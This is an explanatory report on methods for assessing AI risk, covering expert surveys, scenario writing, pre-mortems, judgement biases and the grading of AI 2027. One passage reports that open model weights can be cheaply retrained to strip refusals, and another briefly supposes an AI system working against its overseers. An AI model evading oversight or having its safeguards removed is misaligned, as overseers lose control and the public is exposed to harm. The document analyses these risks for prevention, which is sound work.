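The largest recent attempt to ask experts for totals is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by MIT researchers. It surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

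For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this first assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and organisations took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

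Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, or three-quarters of them. With pragmatic measures, it stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
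| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) were the other two risks that stayed above 10%. The experts evidently believed that ordinary precautions would help, but the study didn't specify any. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have had different policies in mind, so a regulator can't use the fall from 21% to 12% to estimate what any particular safeguard would achieve.

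The results are hard to use in a single assessment because the definition of catastrophe covers harms of very different sizes. American regulators value a statistical life at $9 million, so a million deaths would come to $9 trillion, 90 times the financial threshold. One expert might have been thinking of an epidemic and another of a year of very expensive cybercrime, and both answers would count towards the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The developer in case B therefore can't use that figure as the probability of an epidemic, let alone the probability that its own model would cause one.

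The percentages can't be added up either. If 18 risks each had a 10% probability and were unrelated, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same event caused all 18, the probability would be 10%. The experts didn't estimate the combined probability, and some categories overlap. A biological weapon made with AI could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon.

The study gives a margin of error for each average, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. This shows how far the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. A larger panel would narrow the margin even if everyone on it was wrong. The number of experts behind each average varied from 34 to 163 because they rated only the risks they knew about.

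### Would other forecasters agree?

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because the questions required technical knowledge, but they say specialists may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they consider 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Earlier research found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and those who study a particular danger may worry about it more than about other dangers.

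Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Much of the difference may come from the questions, since one tournament set its threshold for catastrophe at about 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. A factor of ten is enough to change the decision of a developer whose break-even probability is 0.2%.

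If no catastrophe happens by 2030, that will be little evidence of whether the true probability was 1% or 20%, because the outcome was likely in either case. Forecasters can build a track record on frequent, short-term questions, such as when a model will pass a given test, and that record is a reason to trust one forecaster over another on similar questions. It is weaker evidence of how well they can forecast a biological attack, which depends on attackers' choices as well as on how fast AI improves.

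### The argument over numbers

Some critics think numbers of this kind do more harm than good. An essay in Breakthrough Journal rejects much of the talk about "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Its two authors say they have no special expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers on environmental disputes, where they learned to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims about catastrophe. They accept that governments, criminals and other groups could use AI to do terrible damage, but they think speculation about extinction has drawn attention away from this.

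The essay illustrates the problem with a 2025 RAND study of how AI might cause human extinction. According to the essay, the study ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but considered deliberate heating of the climate plausible because AI might secretly produce enormous quantities of potent greenhouse gases. The essay asks why an AI system able to take over so much industry in secret couldn't also build more warheads. Each conclusion depends on what its scenario holds fixed, as would any probability attached to it.

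This objection is strong against a single number with no reasoning behind it, but weaker against a model with stages, because a reader can see the assumption about warheads and challenge it. SaferAI makes the same point with the history of nuclear power. In 1975 the American nuclear regulator published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. One adviser had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The report drew heavy criticism, and in 1979 the regulator partly rejected its findings. But the report had found that apparently minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with events of that kind.

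The precedent supports building such models more than it supports trusting their totals. A reactor also has a known design, and its parts don't adapt when an engineer fixes a fault. Attackers do adapt to defenses, so an estimate of their success can become wrong because defenders acted on it.

Defenders of numbers also reply that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states one. If the developer in case B accepts the $2 billion and $1 trillion figures and releases the model to gain the benefits, it is acting as if the added probability of an epidemic were below 0.2%. Refusing to write down the number makes this judgement harder for others to criticise.

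The reply is partly right, but the decision implies only a limit on the probability. The developer might put the probability at 0.1% or at one in a billion, and its decision wouldn't show which. The reply also holds only if the developer is weighing expected harms against expected benefits. If it withholds the model because it won't take any avoidable chance of an epidemic, its decision implies no probability. So the argument justifies asking a developer what probability its decision depends on, but it doesn't show that the developer, or anyone else, knows the true probability.

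### Intervals and strength of knowledge

An assessor can avoid both false precision and silence by giving a range of probabilities and stating how good the evidence for it is. Wilson and colleagues give the example of an AI model that might produce inaccurate information. Instead of putting the chance at 40%, an assessor could put it between 25% and 50%. This means the assessor believes the error is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in one. The range describes what the assessor believes given the available evidence, not how often the error has occurred.

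Two assessors can give the same range even when one has run hundreds of trials on a system whose performance varies and the other has only a few old reports and an educated guess. A rating of strong, moderate or weak knowledge, like those in the summary for case A, shows this difference. Wilson and colleagues intend such ratings mainly for the decision-maker, who has to choose whether to gather more evidence first.

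In case B, the developer might report that the release would add between 0.02% and 2% to the probability of an epidemic, and that its knowledge is weak because the estimate for the final stage rests entirely on judgement. This is more honest than a single figure of 0.2% and more informative than "unlikely". But the developer should also give reasons for both ends of the range, because an assessor who wants approval can lower the upper end slightly. It should publish the estimate for each stage so that critics can see which one produced the 2%.

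A range also helps the developer work out what would have to change. Even if the first and third stages are at their highest values, 40% and 50%, the total stays below 0.2% as long as the novice has less than a 1% chance of making a working pathogen. The developer could make that a condition of release and strengthen its safeguards until it had evidence that the condition was met. A trial could supply the evidence, but about 300 novices would have to try and all fail to support the claim with 95% confidence. If there might be five attempts instead of one, the 1% limit would fall to about 0.2%, and the trial would need about 1,500 novices.

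## How are scenarios used to find harms that have not happened yet?

Assessors write scenarios to look for harms that nobody has described yet, and the EU Code of Practice requires its signatories to do so. Experts can't estimate the probability of a harm until someone describes it to them. Every estimate for case B, for example, began with an attack that somebody had already thought of.

### What a scenario contains

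Carpenter and colleagues, who write about catastrophes, define a scenario strictly, as a chain of events that ends in a loss. The chain must include every event that matters, and each event has an actor, an action and a context, such as the weather that day. The actors can be people, machines or nature, and a person and a machine can act together. The most useful scenarios also contain at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss, which shows people what they could change.

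A scenario about a fault in a widely used model might have these parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Actors | The model's developer; three banks that use the model to detect fraud; pensioners |
| Steps | The developer updates the model; it starts to treat pension payments as fraud; the banks block them; staff can't release them by hand fast enough |
| Conditions | All three banks rely on the same model; the update arrives the day before pensions are due |
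| Losses | Two million pensioners go unpaid for a week, and some can't buy medicine |
| Stopping points | A bank tries the update on last month's payments first; the banks keep a way to pay without the model |

A forecast states how likely an event is, while a scenario only has to be plausible. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) follow earlier researchers in distinguishing between scenarios about what will happen, what can happen, and how to reach a goal. They consider scenarios about what can happen the most suitable for impact assessment.

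The exact story in a scenario of this kind is always improbable, and the scenario isn't wrong if the event never occurs. The one in the table requires an update that is faulty, affects pensions and arrives on a particular day. If each condition had a 10% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. The assessor should therefore estimate the probability of the whole class of events the story represents, in this case any shared fault that blocks payments. Readers may forget that the exact story is improbable, since a vivid story can seem more likely than it is.

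An assessor may write several scenarios that are all much the same. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* avoids this by varying its scenarios along fixed axes, each with two poles. For biological risks, the 2026 paper uses three axes: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the user is authorised to use the capability for that purpose, and whether access to it is concentrated or diffuse. These give eight combinations, and the developer in case B has considered only one of them, an unauthorised novice who intends harm and uses a widely available model. Changing the first two axes gives a scenario in which an authorised laboratory follows the model's mistaken advice and accidentally releases a pathogen, which safeguards that detect malicious users would not stop.

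### Stories from people who live with the system

Fixed axes cover only the differences the assessor already considers important. Kieslich and colleagues instead asked people outside the assessment team to write the scenarios. In August and September 2023, they recruited 156 EU residents through a survey platform. A third were news consumers, a third were "content creators" such as journalists and copywriters, and a third worked in information technology.

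Each person wrote a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment in five years' time. The story needed a setting, characters with motives, and a plot that led to some impact. People in a pre-test had struggled to imagine unfamiliar characters, so in the main study the main character belonged to the writer's own group. Participants earned £11 each, or about £1,700 in total, with a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories.

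They removed stories that were off topic or probably written by a chatbot, which left 119. Two researchers separately read 30 of these and labelled every harm they found, then merged their labels. One of them labelled the remaining stories, adding labels for new harms, and the whole team discussed the result until they agreed. They also recorded whether each harm fell on individuals, organisations or society, and how far people or AI systems had caused it.

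News consumers, technology developers and content creators all wrote about job losses, errors, and difficulty telling fact from fiction. Only news consumers wrote about mental harm, growing tired of the media, or being confused by contradictory sources. Only technology developers wrote about a loss of control, and only content creators wrote about the blurring of journalism and advertising. Only news consumers raised copyright problems, although content creators might seem more likely to do so. One news consumer described an illustrator recognising his own drawing.

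These differences support asking more than one group, but each group wrote only 35 to 43 usable stories, so a harm could be missing from one group's stories by chance. If 5% of all people would write about a harm, it would be missing from 35 stories about 17% of the time, but from all 119 only about 0.2% of the time. So the study is better evidence that collecting many stories is useful than it is of what any one group tends to overlook.

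It is also weak evidence that ordinary people find harms that experts have missed. The broad themes were mostly familiar: an earlier expert list that Kieslich and colleagues summarise already included trustworthiness, autonomy and labour. A later paper, *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2024), argues that the method can reveal previously unknown impacts but doesn't name one.

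The researchers acknowledge that instructions can bias the stories. The 2023 task didn't tell people which harms to write about, but its introductory material mentioned inaccuracy, poor attribution and bias as limitations of the technology. Inaccuracy and bias then appeared in the stories of all three groups, so it is hard to know how many writers would have thought of them unprompted.

The choice of writers matters just as much. About 89% of the final sample were white, 71% had a degree, and all had said they spoke fluent English. An agency that used the same platform for case A would miss many of the claimants who have the most trouble with official forms. Kieslich and colleagues say that researchers need to build trust with marginalised groups, and that some people will still be unable or unwilling to take part.

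After people in the 2023 study finished their stories, they read about a proposed duty to label AI-generated content and said whether it would have changed what happened. The agency could similarly ask claimants whether their stories would end differently if a caseworker had to phone them before refusing a claim. If most said no, the agency would learn that its planned safeguard had a gap before relying on it.

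### Dark Speculation

Personal experience is less helpful for catastrophes, which few people have lived through. Assessors may instead rely on the historical record and assume that the worst past event is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and colleagues call this the "Lucretius problem", a term from the writer Nassim Taleb.

The assumption fails even if the risk never changes. If each year's worst loss is drawn independently from the same distribution, the worst loss of the next 20 years has a 50% chance of exceeding the worst of the last 20. AI may also change the distribution, by making the worst events worse or by helping people cause very bad ones more often.

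The American government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already makes insurers consider attacks that have never happened. It sends them a scenario and asks how much the attack would cost them. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the time and the wind. Insurers estimate the property damage, the lost business and the claims for injured workers.

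Carpenter and colleagues propose a permanent version for AI, in which one group writes the scenarios and another estimates the risk. An "Agency", which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a catastrophe narrative and sends it to a community of underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost, and revise their estimates for events that have happened. The Agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes them with the narrative, and then writes another narrative.

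Each round should move one more event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. The model depends on nobody forgetting that event afterwards, so the Agency would have to keep good records.

The estimates go into a formula from insurance:

total loss = loss from event 1 + loss from event 2 + … + loss from event N

Both the number of events per year, N, and the size of each loss are uncertain. In the simplest model, they are independent, and the average yearly loss is the average number of events multiplied by the average loss per event.

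Suppose AI failures of a familiar kind happen once every two years and cost $2 billion each, an average of $1 billion a year. Underwriters then study an imagined catastrophe and judge that it would happen once in 50 years and cost $100 billion, which adds $2 billion a year. An analyst who relied only on past failures would report $1 billion a year instead of $3 billion. Carpenter and colleagues allow for analysts who notice some imagined risks without a formal process. If this analyst noticed a quarter of the added risk, she would report $1.5 billion, half the total.

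This advantage comes largely from the model's assumption that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. Real underwriters could all be wrong in the same direction, and no outcome would correct them until the catastrophe happened. The terrorism programme is only a partial precedent because it mainly asks insurers for loss figures. Dark Speculation also requires a probability, which in case B is harder to find than the losses.

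Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to guard against exaggeration by the writers. Underwriters who had no part in the narrative can read it sceptically and conclude that it would almost never happen. This matters most for what Carpenter and colleagues call a "red line event", whose expected loss is high enough for a regulator to ban or delay AI. But separation prevents false alarms only if the underwriters lower their frequency estimates enough as the stories become more extreme. If they are as frightened as the writers, an analyst who ignored the story could reach a better estimate. The model also assumes that the two groups are independent. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the process is worthwhile is to try it.

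They would continue as long as another round was worth more than it cost to write and assess. Its value would come partly from better estimates of loss and partly from ideas for prevention. A more detailed narrative costs more but should make the estimates less erratic.

Publishing every scenario could be dangerous because attackers might learn from it. An AI system working against its overseers might also choose actions the scenarios don't describe. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to correct them.

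The method also deliberately leaves out risks that change slowly. In case A, the loss of privacy accumulates file by file, so there is no single catastrophe for an underwriter to assess. The agency would learn more about this loss from claimants' stories.

### Working back from a disaster

In a pre-mortem, participants assume that a disaster has happened and work back to its causes. In case A, officials could assume that a court has ordered the agency to repay 20,000 people, and then ask why nobody noticed the errors sooner.

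Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of a major terrorist attack involving AI in October 2026. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, explained it in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The researchers counted an attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because some laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds. They wanted to help prevent such an attack, and to prepare for the debate after a first attack so that governments and companies could prevent a second.

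Casper expects that the attackers would use either a model whose weights anyone can download or a poorly protected model that its developer still controls. A developer that controls access can filter dangerous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations and restrict suspicious users. He thinks these measures work well together, though not perfectly. Once the weights are public, people can train the model further to remove its refusals, which he says costs a few thousand dollars at most. He says a search of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, finds about 15,000 models with their refusals removed.

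Working back in this way adds an actor to case B. The earlier estimate covered one novice but not a stranger who removes the model's refusals and uploads the result, perhaps without meaning to hurt anyone. The novice can then use that version without knowing how to defeat the safeguards. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it should assess the model without its refusals, because some users will have it in that form.

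Since a pre-mortem assumes the disaster, it can't show how likely the disaster is. Casper also says "something's eventually going to happen" and that the risks could be credible within months, or a year or two, if they aren't already. He bases this on how AI capabilities have improved and spread. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research and there has been no major incident. A pre-mortem is also better at finding new causes of a known disaster than at finding new kinds of harm, since someone has to choose the disaster first.

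### Scenarios written by language models

Hiring people to write scenarios is slow and expensive, so some researchers have used language models. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used a prompt much like the one for human writers. The model had to write a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, about harm from generative AI in the news. It could not propose solutions, add an analysis or have the characters reflect on the story's meaning, because readers were meant to interpret the story themselves.

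However, the researchers specify the type of harm in the prompt before the model writes anything. The model can turn a listed harm into a story for people to judge, but it isn't asked to find an unlisted one. Kieslich and colleagues describe AHA!, a toolbox for generating examples of harm, which has a similar limit. Its user first describes a planned use of AI and defines the potential risks, then maps out who could be affected and how.

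An assessor who doesn't specify the type of harm might get many versions of one story. When Kieslich and colleagues gave ChatGPT the writing task from their study, it often produced texts with a very similar structure. They treated this structure as one of four signs that a story was AI-generated, along with an AI detector's score and short reading and writing times, and excluded the 17 stories that showed at least two. Stories with similar plots can contain different harms, so an assessor should count the distinct harms in a batch rather than the stories.

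Carpenter and colleagues suggest that people, language models or teams of both could write catastrophe narratives. Using a model to estimate the risk as well would be less wise. SaferAI's simulated experts, for example, gave much lower estimates of some quantities than its human experts did. If the same model wrote a narrative and then estimated its probability, the two steps would also lose the independence that Dark Speculation depends on.

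### A scenario for the benefits agency

Suppose the agency in case A asks claimants, caseworkers and clinic staff for short stories and gives them no list of harms. A nurse might write this one:

> Ana has epilepsy and lives two hours from the clinic. For the past year her doctor has treated her by phone. The clinic keeps its notes on phone calls in a separate system that the benefits agency's software can't read, so her file shows no appointments for eleven months. The software flags her claim. Her caseworker, who has 70 flags to clear that day, refuses the claim. Ana is exhausted and doesn't appeal. The housing office sees the refusal and suspends her rent support while it checks for fraud. Word spreads at the clinic that phone patients lose their benefits. Some start making the long journey, and others stop asking for help. A year later, the agency retrains the software on its own past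 decisions and announces that accuracy has improved. The decision to refuse Ana's claim counts as correct because she didn't appeal.

The story adds four entries to the assessment:

| New entry | Who bears the harm | What the agency still doesn't know | Where it could stop the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software can't see phone appointments | Patients treated by phone | How many valid claims it flags for this reason | Obtain the phone notes before refusing a claim |
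| A refusal leads another office to suspend payments | Claimants who also receive rent support | How often the housing office does this | Require the housing office to check the facts first |
| Patients avoid phone treatment | Patients, including some who have never made a claim | Whether people would really change how they seek care | Tell clinics and patients that phone treatment counts |
| Refusals without an appeal count as correct | Future claimants | How many of those refusals were wrong | Recheck a random sample before retraining |

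The third column has many gaps, but the agency can now investigate them. The trial on old files would have missed the first problem if those files came from a time when few doctors treated patients by phone. Suppose that phone patients now make 100,000 valid claims a year, and the agency checks recent files and finds that the software wrongly flags 10% of these claims. If caseworkers catch half of these errors, 5,000 more people a year will lose money they are entitled to.

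Adding that to the 4,000 wrongful refusals in the break-even calculation gives 9,000, so the average harm needed to cancel the $20 million saving falls from $5,000 a person to about $2,200. The last entry could make the assessment itself less reliable than the others would, because the agency's measured error rate could fall while the software learned to repeat its mistakes.

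## Are scenarios an adequate basis for a deployment decision?

The nurse's story gave the agency in case A four problems to investigate. An official might also want it to show how likely those problems are, or whether the agency's rollout plan could cope with them. Scenarios are much better at identifying harms than at showing how likely they are. They can also test a plan, if someone runs the plan through many of them.

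### Noticing what a list leaves out

An official who reads a finished list of harms may assume that it covers most of what could go wrong.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this assumption with diagrams that sort the reasons a car might not start into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how college students estimated the share of starting failures that came from each branch. One group saw six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three named branches and "all other problems". The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

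Students who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing causes into "other". They moved only a small part of them, and professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience also fell well short:

| Who saw a shortened diagram | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share due, judging by the full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
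| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely, so a short list can make the whole hazard look smaller.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. Their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that, moving about 40% of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16% for students given the same diagram. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, likewise found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't allow fully for what was missing.

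The groups were small, and the last column of the table is based on other people's opinions rather than repair records. The students who saw the full diagram may have been the ones who were wrong, because naming a cause can make it seem more common. Either way, people's sense of how much was missing depended on which version of the diagram they saw. An official who reads a list of five harms and the line "other effects: minor" is likewise judging what is missing from a list that someone else chose.

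Assessors can look for missing entries where experts have overlooked them before. Slovic and colleagues collected examples from other technologies, and four of them suggest questions for case A:

| What experts overlooked | Past example | Question for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Poorly trained operators at Three Mile Island misdiagnosed the reactor's problems | What does a caseworker do with a flag that she doesn't understand? |
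| Slow, cumulative effects | Scientists were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems | Do claimants gradually tell their doctors less? |
| People's response to a safeguard | Levees encouraged building on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose | Do caseworkers read claims less carefully because software has already checked them? |
| One cause that disables several safeguards | A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems | Do all the checks depend on the same overworked staff? |

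### Reading a probability off a story

Each extra condition made the story of the blocked pension payments less probable. In general, for any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People's estimates often break this rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

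The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the longer story easier to believe. Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Officials usually see only one version too. If the developer in case B describes the novice's motives, his rented garage and his first failed attempts, a reader may think an attack is more likely than if the developer had written only "a novice makes a pathogen", even though the longer description covers fewer attacks.

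Estimates can also grow when someone splits an event into cases. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) reported how Stanford students judged causes of death in the United States. Students who considered "natural causes" as a whole put them at 58% of deaths. When students considered the components, they gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. For unnatural causes the figure rose from 32% to 53%. The theory is that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more explicit description brings more evidence to mind. If A consists of two separate cases, A₁ and A₂, the typical pattern is:

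judged P(A) ≤ judged P(A₁) + judged P(A₂)

The true probabilities would be equal. Fischhoff and colleagues had found something similar with their diagrams. According to the abstract of *Fault Trees*, a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches.

This matters when an estimate is close to the point where the decision would change. Suppose biologists advising the developer in case B put the added probability of an epidemic at 0.15%, just below the break-even figure of 0.2%. The developer then asks separately about a lone novice, a small group and a disgruntled scientist, and the biologists answer 0.1% for each. If the three scenarios don't overlap, the total is 0.3%, and the release no longer looks worthwhile, even though the biologists have learned nothing new about the model.

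In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) asked political experts to work through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, including the possible secession of Quebec. Imagining each outcome in detail made it seem more likely, and the experts ended up giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among those he called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and were generally the better forecasters. Their willingness to take each scenario seriously made them more susceptible, although it helped them in other forecasting tasks.

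A higher estimate may be more accurate, for example if the expert forgot about small groups at first. The developer can't tell from the two totals whether 0.15% or 0.3% is closer to the truth. But probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes are always wrong if they add up to more than 100%. Assessors can prevent that error as the MIT team did, by asking experts to divide exactly 100 points among the outcomes, with "none of these" as an extra option.

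Adding up the probabilities of an ordinary collection of scenarios would count some harms twice, because the scenarios overlap. In case A, missing phone notes and overworked caseworkers can occur in the same year and harm the same claimant. Carpenter and colleagues point out that standard probability theory requires precisely described, separate events.

Merely discussing a hazard can make it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues recall that scientists who had warned of hypothetical dangers from recombinant DNA research, in which biologists combine genetic material from different organisms, soon regretted speaking up. Frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and people lost sight of how speculative they were. The agency should still report its scenarios, but it should make sure that a scenario's place in the summary doesn't depend on how well someone told it.

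### The grading of *AI 2027*

Some scenario writers want to predict. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might develop until it far exceeds human abilities. It has one ending in which developers slow down and another in which they race. The writers said they aimed for predictive accuracy but accepted that a concrete story is only one of many possible futures. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of them says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed account gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely.

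Readers didn't always keep this in mind. In November 2025 the writers added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be improbable. If a forecaster gave 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, she would be 85% sure that human-level AI would not arrive in 2027.

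The scenario contained enough dates and numbers for its writers to grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) divides the actual pace of change in each quantity by the scenario's pace, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. It puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as AI agents that impressed people but were unreliable in practice, were on schedule.

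The results for individual measures differed widely:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The overall grade depends on how the writers combined such results. They averaged several categories and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, and they didn't want to give that topic so much weight. To their credit, they chose the less flattering figure and explained why.

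Other choices were harder to settle. The length of coding task that AI systems could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace in one version of the forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace in the version on the published graph, which contained an error. The forecasters had also predicted how much AI would speed up AI research. After publication, they decided that their starting estimate had been too high, and AI Futures Project explained that their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. A low grade on this measure is therefore partly due to that initial overestimate rather than to slow progress since.

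By August, the estimate of progress had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). But the writers had also removed older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which, for a coding test, had been clearly wrong. Their largest error was now about how much the public would care about AI, although they suspected that they had chosen a poor survey to measure it. They considered the account of early 2026 very accurate but called the account of mid-2026 "more of a miss", because the Chinese government did not appear to have merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

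METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. In nine months, assessed progress had gone from well behind the scenario to ahead of it on one important measure, so an official who had treated the February grade as final would have been relying on an out-of-date assessment by the end of the year.

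Grading a scenario is useful because it shows whether particular steps happened when the writers said they would, though few scenarios are precise enough to grade. A grade can't show how likely the later steps are, because these include the most harmful events and depend on different causes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them considers benchmarks a poor guide to it. Scoring their benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle that disagreement. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* argued that the scenario's claims about whether AI systems are "aligned" (pursue the goals their developers intend) can't be graded until something goes badly wrong.

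Grading works better as a warning system. The agency in case A could include early, checkable steps in its own scenarios. If missing phone notes are going to cause wrongful refusals, the share of flagged claimants with no recorded appointments should rise first, and the agency could measure that share every month.

### Testing a plan instead of predicting

Many scenarios only have to be plausible, so scenario writers can fairly object to being judged by the experiments on probability. A scenario can still help an official work out what would happen to a plan under certain conditions. Kieslich and colleagues similarly treat managing unknown future effects as a choice between more and less desirable futures, in which assessors look for the people and moments that could change the outcome.

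Robust decision making turns this idea into a procedure. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy. An ordinary analysis asks people to agree on what is likely and then looks for the best plan. Robust decision making starts with the plans and looks for the conditions under which they fail:

1. Analysts and officials list the plans, the facts they are uncertain about, and the results they care about. They build a model that connects them.
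2. A computer runs every plan through many futures, often hundreds or thousands, each a different combination of the uncertain facts. Nobody has to give the futures probabilities at this stage.
3. The analysts search the results for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Officials revise the plans to survive those conditions, or add new plans, and the analysts run them all again.

Officials still have to judge whether the remaining failure conditions are plausible enough to worry about. But people who disagree about the probabilities can often agree on the conditions under which a plan would fail, which narrows their disagreement.

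A small version for case A needs only three plans and four futures. Suppose that the improved system wrongly flags 8,000 valid claims a year and that caseworkers catch half of these errors, which leaves the 4,000 wrongful refusals used in the break-even calculation. The agency has said that it will accept no more than 4,000 in the first year. It could:

- launch in every office at once;
- launch in a tenth of its offices for six months, recheck a random sample of refusals, and expand only if the error rate is no higher than expected;
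- launch everywhere, but require a caseworker to phone each claimant before refusing a claim, which prevents 80% of the wrongful refusals that would otherwise remain.

In one future, the trial was right. In another, overworked caseworkers catch only a fifth of the errors, and hurried phone calls prevent only a fifth of the rest. In another, the software can't see phone appointments and wrongly flags 10,000 more claims. In the last, benefit rules change after six months, and the software wrongly flags 30,000 more claims before the end of the year. The numbers are invented, and the table gives wrongful refusals in the first year:

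| Future | Every office at once | A tenth of offices first | Every office, with phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial was right | 4,000 | 2,200 | 800 |
| Caseworkers are overworked | 6,400 (fails) | 640 | 5,120 (fails) |
| Phone appointments are missing | 9,000 (fails) | 900 | 1,800 |
| Benefit rules change | 19,000 (fails) | 17,200 (fails) | 3,800 |

Launching everywhere passes only if the trial was right, and then only barely. The gradual launch deals well with problems present from the start, because the agency finds them before it expands. It does little about a rule change after the expansion. The phone calls help with that change, but they fail when caseworkers are too busy to make them properly. The gradual launch fails in one of the four futures, but this doesn't mean it has a 25% chance of failing, since the agency chose the futures and could have written ten more about rule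 changes.

The next step is to find exactly where a plan starts to fail. With phone calls, the number of wrongful refusals is:

wrong flags × (1 − share caseworkers catch) × (1 − share of the rest that calls prevent)

If caseworkers catch only a fifth of 8,000 wrong flags, 6,400 remain, and the calls must prevent at least 37.5% of those to keep the total to 4,000 or fewer. The agency can use this figure without knowing how likely its staff are to be overworked. It can measure in a busy office whether the calls prevent that many.

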